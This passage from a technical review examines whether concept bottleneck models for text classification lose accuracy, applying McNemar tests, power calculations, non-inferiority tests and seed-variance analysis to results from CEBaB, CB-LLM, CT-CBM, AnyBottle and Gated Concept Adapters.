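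| | Bottleneck right | Bottleneck wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 1,114 | 88 |
| Black box wrong | 81 | 402 |

The gap is (88 − 81)/1,685, or 0.4 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers on the same items, asks whether a split of 88 to 81 is more uneven than fair coin tosses would produce. Let b be the number of reviews that only the black box got right, and c the number that only the bottleneck got right. Then

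χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 7²/169 = 0.29.

If the models were equally accurate, this number would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only 5% of the time. The value here, 0.29, is far below that threshold. In 169 fair coin tosses, the split would be at least as uneven as 88 to 81 about 60% of the time.

The same counts give a standard error for the gap. Each review contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the models. If d is the share of reviews on which exactly one model is right, and g is the gap, then

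SE of the gap = √((d − g²)/n) = √(0.10/1,685) = 0.77 points.

The 95% interval for the accuracy loss is 0.4 ± 1.5 points, or −1.1 to +1.9, so the result is compatible with a small gain, no change, or a loss of almost two points.

The two models may disagree on more than 10% of the reviews. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) fits a formula that predicts how often strong models agree on the GLUE tasks from their accuracies. For two models with accuracies near 71%, it predicts disagreement on about 17% of items. But the formula was fitted to more accurate models, and two versions of one backbone probably agree more often than two unrelated models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of an accuracy gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's accuracy.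 On CEBaB that would be 1.1 points, which corresponds to disagreement on 20% of the reviews.

The table shows how much depends on this unpublished number. The last column anticipates the calculation in the next part.

| Share of reviews where only one model is right | Standard error of the gap | 95% range | Reviews needed to detect a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | ±1.1 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | ±1.5 | 49,000 |
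| 17% | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 83,000 |
| 20% | 1.1 | ±2.1 | 98,000 |
| 41% (unrelated errors) | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 201,000 |

Researchers could remove the uncertainty by publishing each model's prediction for each test review, a file of a few kilobytes.

Statistical tests only account for chance. The LSTM's 15.9-point gain on the same reviews is more than nine standard errors, even without pairing the results by review. A lucky choice of test reviews therefore can't explain the gain, but the weak baseline or the extra concept labels still could.

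### The test set that a 0.4-point gap would need

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that exists. Suppose the bottleneck lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.4 points and the models disagree on 10% of reviews. With 1,685 reviews, McNemar's test would have a power of only about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of finding a significant difference if there were no loss.

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. To reach it, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to cross the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 so that four out of five samples land beyond it. Solving for the number of reviews gives

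n ≈ 2.8² × d/g² = 7.85 × 0.10/0.004² ≈ 49,000.

This is 29 times the CEBaB test set, and almost ten times all the CEBaB reviews that Tan and colleagues used for training, development and testing. The number of reviews needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many reviews. By the same formula, 1,685 reviews are enough to detect a gap of about 2.2 points. Only GPT-2, with a gap of 2.65 points, reaches that size among the three transformers tested on the original CEBaB data.

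Card and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which two models disagree on 10% of items and one is truly two points better. The power is about 25% with 500 test items and nearly 80% with 2,000. When the experiment with 500 items does find a significant difference, that difference is on average 1.9 times the true one. A small test can reach significance only when luck has inflated the gap, so published significant results from such tests tend to be exaggerated.

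Underpowered comparisons were common in language research in 2020. Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of improved accuracy on the GLUE tasks from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test on the test data. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the improvements would have been significant. For MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the test set has 1,725 items, and they estimated that a new model had to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the result to be reliable. The average claimed improvement was 0.63 points. They suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and the film-review task SST-2. CEBaB's test set is slightly smaller than either, and accuracy on it is much lower, which allows two models to disagree on a larger share of the items.

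### "No significant difference" is not "equal"

If an experiment's statistical power is low enough, the difference between almost any two models will not be significant. Researchers can therefore easily report that an interpretable model is no worse than a black-box one, although low power also makes it hard to show that a new model is better.

The original film reviews are an extreme case. Suppose the two models disagree on five of the 50 reviews and the black box is right on all five, so the bottleneck loses ten points of accuracy. The χ² formula is unreliable with so few reviews, but the exact probability that five fair coin tosses all land on the same side is one in 16, or 6.25%. That is above 5%, so a researcher could truthfully report that the ten-point loss was not statistically significant.

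A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the interpretable model is worse by at least some margin M, and drops this assumption only if the data contradict it. M is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy that would still count as no meaningful loss, and researchers have to fix it before they see the results. With the usual 5% risk of error, the interpretable model passes if

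gap + 1.645 × SE < M.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only errors in one direction matter. For the RoBERTa example, the left side is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.77, or about 1.7 points, so the bottleneck passes with a margin of two points but not with a margin of one. If the models disagree on 20% of the reviews instead of 10%, the left side rises to 2.2 points, and the bottleneck fails with either margin.

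An equivalence test requires the gap to be credibly above −M as well as below M, so it consists of two one-sided tests. In the example, both succeed if the interval 0.4 ± 1.3 lies entirely between −M and M. The interval runs from −0.9 to 1.7, so the test shows equivalence within two points but not within one. A non-inferiority test is usually enough for the question of lost accuracy, because it doesn't matter there whether the bottleneck improves the model.

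Researchers have to choose the margin, the largest accuracy loss they will accept, because a statistical test can't determine it. On CEBaB, the black-box RoBERTa is only 2.6 points more accurate than the black-box BERT, so a two-point margin would allow a bottleneck to cancel most of the benefit of the better backbone. A one-point margin seems easier to defend, but it requires a larger test set. If the true gap is zero and the models disagree on 10% of reviews, 80% power requires about 6,200 reviews. If the true gap is 0.4 points, with the same disagreement rate, it requires about 17,000, because the true gap is then only 0.6 points below the margin.

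Work on language models has begun to use tests of this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a design by Kaplan (2026) that uses paired comparisons and equivalence bounds fixed in advance. Kaplan's design also checks the experiment itself with a null test and positive controls. The null test compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The positive controls are cases with a known effect that the experiment should detect. For a concept bottleneck, a null test could compare two black-box models trained with different random numbers. A positive control could be a model trained on 100 deliberately mislabelled reviews, as in the CLIF experiments. If the experiment failed to detect the resulting loss of accuracy, it could not support a claim that the bottleneck is harmless.

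### Training the same model twice

The standard errors so far account only for chance in the choice of test reviews. Training also involves chance, because fine-tuning starts the new output layer with random weights and goes through the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a different model.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples. It was 6.9 points on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has 2,500. The difference arose partly because some runs on the small tasks failed completely and did little better than always guessing the most common label. The initial weights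 and the order of the training examples, both set by the seeds, affected accuracy about equally.

The original CEBaB data have 1,755 training reviews, fewer than RTE, though Dodge and colleagues used a larger and less stable BERT than many of the comparisons here use. As a rough check, we can compare the two 2023 papers' scores for the ordinary BERT on CEBaB. One reports 68.75%, averaged over six runs, and the SparseCBM paper by Tan and colleagues reports 67.9%, averaged over three. Both used the same data split, so seeds and training settings probably explain the difference of almost a point, which is more than twice RoBERTa's gap.

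Averaging over six runs divides the variance due to seeds by six. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the average of six has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the gap between two such averages has a standard error of 0.6 points. If single runs vary as much as they do on RTE, the standard error of the gap is still four points. But all six runs are tested on the same 1,685 reviews, so if those reviews happen to favour the black box, averaging does not remove that advantage.

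The two kinds of chance also overlap, since some of the disagreement between a black box and a bottleneck is the disagreement one would find between two runs of either. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured how often copies of the smaller BERT that differ only in the fine-tuning seed give the same answer. The copies agreed on 97.1% of SST-2 items, 91.7% of MRPC items and 74.3% of RTE items. Let s be the share of items on which two runs of the same model disagree, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both models. With k runs of each model, the d in the standard error becomes

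(d − s) + s/k.

The term d − s is the lasting disagreement between the two kinds of model, and s/k is the seed noise that remains after averaging k runs. Suppose d is 10% on CEBaB and s is 8%, roughly as on MRPC. Averaging six runs then reduces the 10% to 2% + 1.3%, or 3.3%. The standard error of the gap falls from 0.77 to 0.44 points, and the 95% interval for RoBERTa narrows to between −0.5 and +1.3 points. The bottleneck still narrowly fails the non-inferiority test with a one-point margin, because the upper bound, 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.44, is 1.1 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 0.34 points, because the 2% would remain. The calculation assumes that seed noise is independent across reviews, which is false when a whole run fails.

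Averaging six runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise, provided that researchers also account for the choice of test reviews. Wang found the same pattern in generative models, where variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a paired comparison with one answer per question needs a difference of about eight points to be statistically significant. Averaging many answers per question reduces this to between two and four points. Wang warns against the common practice of computing error bars only from the spread between runs, because that spread leaves out the choice of questions. Tan and colleagues show confidence intervals in their chart of the trade-off but not in their table of accuracies, and they do not explain which source of variation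 the intervals cover.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed misses differences between pretraining runs, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained BERT. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT from scratch. On most GLUE tasks, fine-tuned copies from different pretraining runs agreed only one or two points less often than those from the same run. On sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points with the pretraining seed. A gap that researchers measure only on the BERT that Google released might therefore differ with another pretraining run.

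Sellam and colleagues also provide a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for variation in both seeds and test items. It draws a new set of seeds at random from those available, allowing repeats, and does the same for the test items. It then recomputes the gap on this sample and repeats the process a thousand times. In a paired comparison, both models use the same drawn seeds and items. The share of samples in which the gap has the wrong sign serves as the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could explain a result. In one of their experiments, on a method for reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.132. It fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and to 0.053 when they resampled only the test items. Considering only seeds would therefore have suggested a clear effect that the full analysis does not support.

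### Many comparisons and the best of several models

The four-backbone comparison contains 24 gaps between a black box and a bottleneck. If none of the gaps were real and all were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each gap has to be significant at about the 0.2% level. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to re-examine a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons among the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

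The correction matters most when someone picks out a single favourable result. The bottleneck beat transformers in only two of 18 comparisons, both with MixUp on the augmented film reviews, and it would be easy to cite either win alone. If the true gaps there were close to zero, one might expect about two such narrow wins by chance.

Choosing the best of several models creates a similar bias. Suppose a team tries ten equally accurate versions of a bottleneck, and luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the ten will on average look 0.8 points better than it is. Dodge and colleagues varied only the random seeds when training the larger BERT on RTE, and their best run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers. They chose and scored that run on the same 277 validation examples, so part of the improvement would probably vanish on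 new examples.

The bottleneck scores of Tan and colleagues may also be biased upward. They tried five values of γ, the weight of the concept labels, and report "the most effective results", but they don't say whether they chose γ on the development set or the test set. If they used the test set, the bottleneck's scores are somewhat too high. The black box has no γ to tune, so its scores would not be inflated in the same way, and the true loss would be larger than the table shows.

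Several weak results can also add up to stronger evidence. The transformers lost all twelve comparisons without MixUp, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times if the comparisons were independent and each equally likely to go either way. But they aren't independent, because all three backbones were tested on the same reviews, and the augmented test sets contain the original ones. If the results on each data set always rose and fell together, the twelve losses would be only as strong as two independent losses, which would happen by chance one time in four.

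Averaging the sizes of the gaps uses more of the information. On the original CEBaB data, the three transformers lost 1.5 points on average. If each gap has a standard error of 0.77, the standard error of their average is between 0.44 (if the three errors are independent) and 0.77 (if they are identical). The average loss is 1.9 to 3.4 standard errors from zero. This is decent evidence that a bottleneck lowers these backbones' accuracy on CEBaB, though RoBERTa's result could easily be due to chance.

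An average accuracy gap across data sets should give larger test sets more weight. RoBERTa lost 0.38 points on the 1,685 restaurant reviews in CEBaB and 1.77 on the 50 film reviews. The plain average of the two is 1.1 points, but its standard error is 2.3, three times that of the CEBaB gap alone, because the film test counts for half. Weighting each gap by its number of reviews gives 0.42 points with a standard error of 0.76. The film reviews then hardly affect the result, which is appropriate for such a small sample. This weighting makes sense if the true gap is similar on both tasks. If it differs, it is better to report the two gaps separately, because a single average hides the difference.

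### One point near 99%

How much a point of lost accuracy matters depends on the error rate before the loss. On the original CEBaB data, the bottleneck raised GPT-2's error rate from 33.3% to 36.0%, a gap of 2.65 points, or 8% more errors. On the augmented film reviews, the bottleneck without MixUp lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 99.13% to 98.45%. That gap is only 0.68 points, but the error rate rose from 0.87% to 1.55%, or 78% more errors. Someone correcting every mistake by hand would notice the second change far more.

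The standard error of an accuracy near 99% is small, but the conclusion rests on very few reviews. On 1,050 film reviews, these accuracies correspond to about 9 errors for the black box and 16 for the bottleneck. If the bottleneck made the same 9 errors and 7 more, the models disagree on 7 reviews, and the black box is right on all of them. Seven fair coin tosses would all land the same way 1.6% of the time. If the two models made entirely different errors, they disagree on 25 reviews, and the black box is right on 16 of them. Twenty-five fair tosses would split at least this unevenly 23% of the time. Whether the same two accuracies differ significantly therefore depends on which reviews each model got wrong.

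The margin for a non-inferiority test should also depend on the error rate. Losing one point of accuracy increases the number of errors by about 3% for a model at 71% accuracy but more than doubles it for a model at 99.13%.

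## Concept bottlenecks with machine-generated concepts

The human concept labels in the comparisons so far cover about 5,000 restaurant reviews and 200 film reviews, so the tests could detect only fairly large accuracy gaps. If a program supplies the concepts and their labels, researchers can build a bottleneck for almost any classification task and test it on tens of thousands of texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called CB-LLM. Ten of its twelve bottleneck classifiers come within one percentage point of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. This accuracy depends on a training step that adds information about the correct class to the concept labels, at least for RoBERTa and GPT-2, the models for which the paper also reports results without that step.

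### The five steps of CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues used four data sets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The task in both is to tell positive from negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBpedia contains short encyclopedia entries on 14 kinds of subject, such as companies, plants and albums.

In the first step, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. The prompt for negative Yelp reviews contains four examples written by people, including "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food", and a request for 100 more. One prompt per class is enough, and the four data sets end up with 208, 248, 216 and 476 concepts.

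The second step scores every training text on every concept. A sentence embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the dot product of the concept's list and the text's list, which is high if the two are close in meaning. This takes much less computation than asking a language model whether each concept applies to each text. For DBpedia, asking a language model would take about 267 million queries, while the embedding model needed less than two hours.

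The third step, Automatic Concept Correction, revises these scores using the class labels. In the fourth step, the backbone and a new concept layer learn to produce activations that resemble the revised scores.

The fifth step replaces negative activations with zero, because a negative value for "Overpriced" could mean either that the place is cheap or that the review doesn't mention prices. It then trains a linear layer to predict the class from the activations. A penalty on the layer's weights pushes many of them to zero, so fewer concepts affect each class. In the GPT-2 and Gemma experiments, this sparsity changed the accuracy of the corrected models by at most 0.22 points.

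The finished model meets the causal test for interpretability by design. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive.

### How the correction uses the true class

Let S(x)ᵢ be the similarity between text x and concept i, let M(i) be the class for which ChatGPT listed that concept, and let y be the true class of the text. The corrected score is

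S′(x)ᵢ = S(x)ᵢ if S(x)ᵢ > 0 and M(i) = y,
S′(x)ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a customer loved the lobster but found it far too expensive, and gave a negative rating. With invented similarities, the correction works like this:

| Concept | Listed for | Similarity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | negative | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rude staff | negative | −0.05 | 0 |
| Amazing flavors | positive | 0.40 | 0 |
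| Generous portion sizes | positive | 0.15 | 0 |

The customer praised the food, but "Amazing flavors" gets a zero because the review as a whole is negative.

After the correction, only concepts of the true class have scores above zero, so anyone could identify a training text's class from its concept scores. A concept layer that reproduced these scores perfectly would therefore also classify perfectly, so training the layer on them amounts to training it on the classes.

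The correction uses class labels only in training. For a test review, the network predicts the concept scores from the text alone. The black box learns from the same class labels, so the bottleneck's only additional supervision comes from the embedding model's similarity scores.

The correction may also explain why CB-LLM does well with sequential training, which was less accurate than joint training in the four-backbone comparison. The backbone still learns only from concept scores, but the corrected scores contain information about the class labels. CB-LLM's accuracy doesn't show whether a concept trained this way still matches its name.

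### Accuracy with and without the correction

The table shows test accuracies in percent and accuracy gaps in percentage points. Sun and colleagues report no uncorrected results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google decoder many times larger than the other two backbones.

| Backbone | Data | Black box | Uncorrected | Gap | Corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 94.62 | 90.12 | +4.50 | 94.07 | +0.55 |
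| | Yelp | 97.78 | 93.12 | +4.66 | 98.06 | −0.28 |
| | AG News | 95.08 | 90.09 | +4.99 | 94.53 | +0.55 |
| | DBpedia | 99.17 | 98.31 | +0.86 | 99.28 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 91.54 | 88.69 | +2.85 | 90.72 | +0.82 |
| | Yelp | 97.62 | 93.47 | +4.15 | 97.26 | +0.36 |
| | AG News | 94.46 | 89.46 | +5.00 | 92.61 | +1.85 |
| | DBpedia | 99.11 | 98.30 | +0.81 | 99.18 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SST-2 | 96.10 | – | – | 95.94 | +0.16 |
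| | Yelp | 96.29 | – | – | 98.60 | −2.31 |
| | AG News | 95.38 | – | – | 94.71 | +0.67 |
| | DBpedia | 99.27 | – | – | 99.33 | −0.06 |

The correction reduces RoBERTa's average loss from 3.8 points to 0.2, and GPT-2's from 3.2 to 0.7. Without it, the embedding model's scores are a rather poor basis for classification. Sun and colleagues compared them with concept labels from Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, which labelled only 1,000 texts per data set. Without the correction, CB-LLM beat this alternative with GPT-2 but scored lower with RoBERTa on three of the four data sets (for example, 90.12% against 92.70% on SST-2), although Sun and colleagues write that it wins even when uncorrected.

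The paper's conclusion puts CB-LLM "within 1% gap" of black-box models. GPT-2 on AG News is an exception, since its bottleneck lost 1.85 points.

The largest difference in the table is Gemma's gain of 2.31 points on Yelp, and it probably comes from a badly tuned black box. The black-box Gemma is more accurate than the black-box RoBERTa and GPT-2 on the other three data sets, but less accurate on Yelp, by 1.5 and 1.3 points respectively. The bottleneck reaches 98.60% on Yelp with the same backbone, so the backbone can do better than the black-box result.

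### Which gaps exceed sampling error

The standard error of an accuracy gap depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Sun and colleagues did not publish this rate, but it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, which it reaches if they never get the same example wrong. The table uses this upper limit, so the real ranges are narrower. The test sizes are those of the standard test sets.

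| Data | Test texts | Widest 95% range | Gaps outside the range | Gaps inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | ±1.3 to ±1.9 | none | all three |
| Yelp | 38,000 | ±0.2 | RoBERTa −0.28, GPT-2 +0.36, Gemma −2.31 | none |
| AG News | 7,600 | ±0.7 to ±0.8 | GPT-2 +1.85 | RoBERTa +0.55, Gemma +0.67 |
| DBpedia | 70,000 | ±0.1 | RoBERTa −0.11 | GPT-2 −0.07, Gemma −0.06 |

Of the five gaps that clearly exceed sampling error, two are losses of accuracy, both with GPT-2. RoBERTa's and Gemma's losses on AG News may also be real, because two versions of one backbone usually share many of their errors. RoBERTa's gap of 0.55 points is statistically significant if its two versions disagree on fewer than 6% of the articles.

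The worst case also allows a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin. The corrected bottleneck passes with all three backbones on Yelp and DBpedia, though Gemma's pass on Yelp means little because its baseline there is so weak. The SST-2 test set is too small to show that any of the three passes.

These ranges leave out the randomness of training. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa on AG News with five seeds and got an average accuracy of 94.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. They also ran CB-LLM once, and it reached 94.53%, exactly as in the original paper. Compared with their average black box, CB-LLM's loss is 0.31 points instead of 0.55. With that much variation between seeds, two single runs of the same model could easily differ by half a point. GPT-2's loss of 1.85 points is too large to explain this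 way, unless its training is far less stable than RoBERTa's.

### Generating text through concepts

A text generator has to choose each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a few concepts can't hold all the information it needs to do this. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side channel alongside their generator's concept layer, and both feed into the layer that scores the tokens. The concepts are the classes of the data set, such as sports or business for AG News.

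Adversarial training is meant to keep predictions from bypassing the concepts. A small classifier is trained to predict the concept from the side channel, while the side channel is trained to produce numbers that make every concept look equally likely to the classifier. Setting one concept to a high value produced text that matched the concept in 21% to 69% of cases without this training, and in 76% to 95% with it.

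The results with Llama-3-8B are:

| Data | Accuracy: black box | Accuracy: bottleneck | Perplexity: black box | Perplexity: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.92 | 96.38 | 84.70 | 116.22 |
| Yelp | 98.51 | 98.55 | 6.62 | 13.03 |
| AG News | 94.93 | 94.39 | 12.52 | 18.25 |
| DBpedia | 99.19 | 99.24 | 41.50 | 37.59 |

Accuracy, measured by how often the most active concept is the right class, is nearly the same as that of a Llama-3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned to predict the class directly. Perplexity rises on three of the four data sets and almost doubles on Yelp.

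Researchers normally compute perplexity by having a model predict text that people wrote. Sun and colleagues instead let each model write text without a prompt, and then measured how well the original Llama-3-8B could predict it. If that model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the perplexity of a text with N tokens is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A perplexity of 6.62 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 6.62 equally likely tokens. An increase from 6.62 to 13.03 adds about one bit of uncertainty per token.

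Sun and colleagues consider this difference small because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. On that scale, 7 and 13 are both good scores. This is a reasonable argument that the bottleneck model still writes fluent sentences, but it doesn't show that the model predicts language as well as before. Dull text also gets a low perplexity, since a repeated stock phrase is easy to predict. A lower score is not always better, so the result on DBpedia may not be a real improvement.

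The increase in perplexity is fairly consistent across backbones. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and the bottleneck had the higher perplexity in ten of the twelve comparisons overall. Adversarial training explains little of the increase on Yelp, where the perplexity was already 12.39 without it. The bottleneck therefore seems to make text generation worse in a way that classification accuracy doesn't measure, though only a test on human-written text could show how much worse.

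### Letting a language model score the concepts

In Text Bottleneck Models, which Ludan and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 proposes concepts after seeing examples that a simple classifier got wrong. It also scores each new text on every concept, and a linear layer predicts the class from those scores. According to Sun and colleagues, the cost of querying GPT-4 limited the method to 250 texts per data set.

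GPT-4 replaces the backbone here, so the black box in a matched comparison would be GPT-4 answering the question directly. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) leaves the method out of its experiments because it does not turn an existing classifier into an interpretable one.

### Adding concepts until the set is complete

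Bhan and colleagues wanted a bottleneck with as few concepts as possible. They call a set of concepts complete if it covers the texts and lets the bottleneck approximately match the black box. Their method, CT-CBM, first has a nine-billion-parameter language model name the topics in each text. It then groups similar topics into concepts, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". It scores each concept by multiplying how much the concept matters to the black box's predictions by how easily a simple rule can detect it in the backbone's output.

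The first version of the bottleneck contains just enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts. The method then trains it both with and without a side channel. If the version without the side channel is much less accurate, the concepts are missing some information, and the method adds more until the concepts alone reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the side channel. It then removes the side channel.

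This threshold is generous. If the version with the side channel scores 91%, a bottleneck that scores 86.5% counts as complete. That 4.5-point loss is larger than almost all the gaps between CB-LLM and the black-box models it was compared with, so completeness in this sense does not guarantee a negligible loss.

Bhan and colleagues compared CT-CBM with CB-LLM and with the method of Tan, Bo and colleagues. The table shows accuracies in percent, and its last column shows how many concepts CT-CBM used. The other two methods used between 41 and 78 concepts. DeBERTa-large is an encoder newer than BERT and more than three times its size.

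| Backbone | Data | Black box | Tan, Bo and colleagues | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 12 |
| | DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 18 |
| | Legal clauses | 95.6 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 13 |
| | Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 15 |
| | Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 14 |
| DeBERTa-large | AG News | 92.0 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 13 |
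| | DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 19 |
| | Legal clauses | 95.9 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 12 |
| | Medical abstracts | 62.6 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 16 |
| | Film genres | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 13 |

On four of the five data sets, CT-CBM's accuracy is within half a point of the black box's or higher. On medical abstracts it loses 6.0 points with BERT and 2.6 with DeBERTa, and the other two methods lose between 2.6 and 6.0. Bhan and colleagues describe CT-CBM's overall accuracy as "very similar" to the black boxes', but that description does not fit the results on medical abstracts.

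Some of the black-box baselines look weak. On legal clauses, all three bottlenecks on DeBERTa beat the black box by about a point, so better tuning might well have raised the black box's score. On AG News, the black-box DeBERTa-large reached 92.0%, while the much smaller RoBERTa reached about 95% in experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Ranjbar and colleagues. Because the DeBERTa-large baseline is about three points below what a smaller model can reach, the bottleneck's 0.4-point gap from it is poor evidence that the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy.

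### Finding the concepts inside the backbone

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the backbone's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Many of these features respond to a recognisable pattern, and the method selects the useful ones before anyone names them.

The selection relies on a black-box "teacher" trained on the same frozen backbone. In each round, the method finds the texts on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher. It then looks at the tokens in those texts that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. From the features active on these tokens, it picks the one that best explains the remaining difference. If R is the table of differences for all texts and classes, and c is the list of a feature's activations over the same texts,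 the feature's score is

‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖.

The score is high if the feature is active on the texts where the bottleneck's predictions need to change. The division keeps features from scoring high just because their activations are large.

On AG News, with Gemma-2-2B as the backbone, AnyBottle needed about 94 concepts and had an accuracy gap of 0.18 points, with a standard deviation of 0.25 over three seeds. On sentences from medical abstracts, which the model sorts into categories such as background, methods and results, it used 100 concepts and had a gap of 0.02 ± 0.23 points.

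Both models use the same frozen backbone, so this comparison isolates the effect of the bottleneck better than most. But the black-box teacher is weaker than a fine-tuned model would be. Its accuracy on AG News is about 90.5%, while the fully fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B of Sun and colleagues reached 95.4%. Replacing a fine-tuned Gemma with AnyBottle would therefore reduce accuracy by about five points, mostly because the backbone stays frozen.

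A second experiment shows how much a gap depends on the teacher. The black-box teacher was Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model that answered a question about each text without any training on the task. On the medical sentences, it scored only about 28%, where guessing among the five classes would give 20%. AnyBottle, whose final layer had learned from the true labels, beat it by 15.9 points.

### How the gap changes with the number of concepts

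A linear bottleneck with enough freely trained units can match any linear classifier on the same backbone. For n classes, n − 1 units are enough because the prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so AG News, with four topics, needs three. Replacing negative activations with zero may require a few more, but both 12 and 216 concepts are well above that number. If a bottleneck of either size loses accuracy, its concepts probably leave out relevant information or the network detects them badly.

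Bhan and colleagues' results on BERT fit this. They trained bottlenecks with all the available concepts and with only the few that CT-CBM selected. The concept labels came from Tan, Bo and colleagues' procedure, from Bhan and colleagues' own procedure, or from both together.

| Source of labels | Concepts used | AG News: number | Gap | Film genres: number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, Bo and colleagues | selected | 12 | +0.4 | 14 | −1.0 |
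| | all | 41 | +0.9 | 68 | +0.1 |
| Bhan and colleagues | selected | 12 | −0.1 | 14 | −0.9 |
| | all | 100 | −0.1 | 100 | +0.4 |
| Both | selected | 12 | −0.1 | 16 | +0.1 |
| | all | 141 | +0.7 | 168 | +0.2 |

Models were never more accurate with the larger set of concepts. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but none suggests that a tenfold increase in concepts improves accuracy. On medical abstracts, where the losses were largest, BERT lost 6.0 points whether it used 15 concepts or 57.

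Accuracy falls if AnyBottle uses too few concepts. Stammer and colleagues trained its last layer to work with any number of concepts, taken in the order they were selected. On AG News it needed about 63 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy, 64 for 95% and 94 for all of it. On the medical sentences the numbers were 47, 62 and 100. With a third fewer concepts, the model would lose up to 5% of its accuracy, or about 4.5 points on AG News. A linear classifier on all 31,477 active features scored 90.42% on AG News, practically the same as AnyBottle's 90.36% with 94 concepts. On the medical sentences the classifier used 25,893 features and scored 2.5 points lower than AnyBottle, perhaps because so many features made it easier to fit chance patterns.

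On AG News, CT-CBM needs 12 concepts and AnyBottle needs 94, probably because they obtain their concepts differently. CT-CBM trains its concept layer, and in most cases the backbone's classifier has already learned the task. AnyBottle can only combine fixed features.

### Tasks with more to distinguish

Sorting news into four topics is an easy task. Ranjbar and colleagues tested their own bottleneck, Gated Concept Adapters, on tasks with more possible answers. The method attaches a small module to each of several layers of the backbone. Each module turns every token into a short list of concept activations, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 can switch off any of them. The model predicts the labels from weighted averages of the activations over the tokens. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, language models name each concept from the phrases that activate it most.

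The first four rows of the table are averages over five seeds and the last two over three. Scores are in percent.

| Task | Backbone | Measure | Black box | Concept adapters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | RoBERTa | accuracy | 94.84 | 94.41 | +0.43 |
| Toxic comments, main label | ModernBERT | F1 | 71.56 | 70.78 | +0.78 |
| Toxic comments, 6 labels | ModernBERT | macro F1 | 59.42 | 57.85 | +1.57 |
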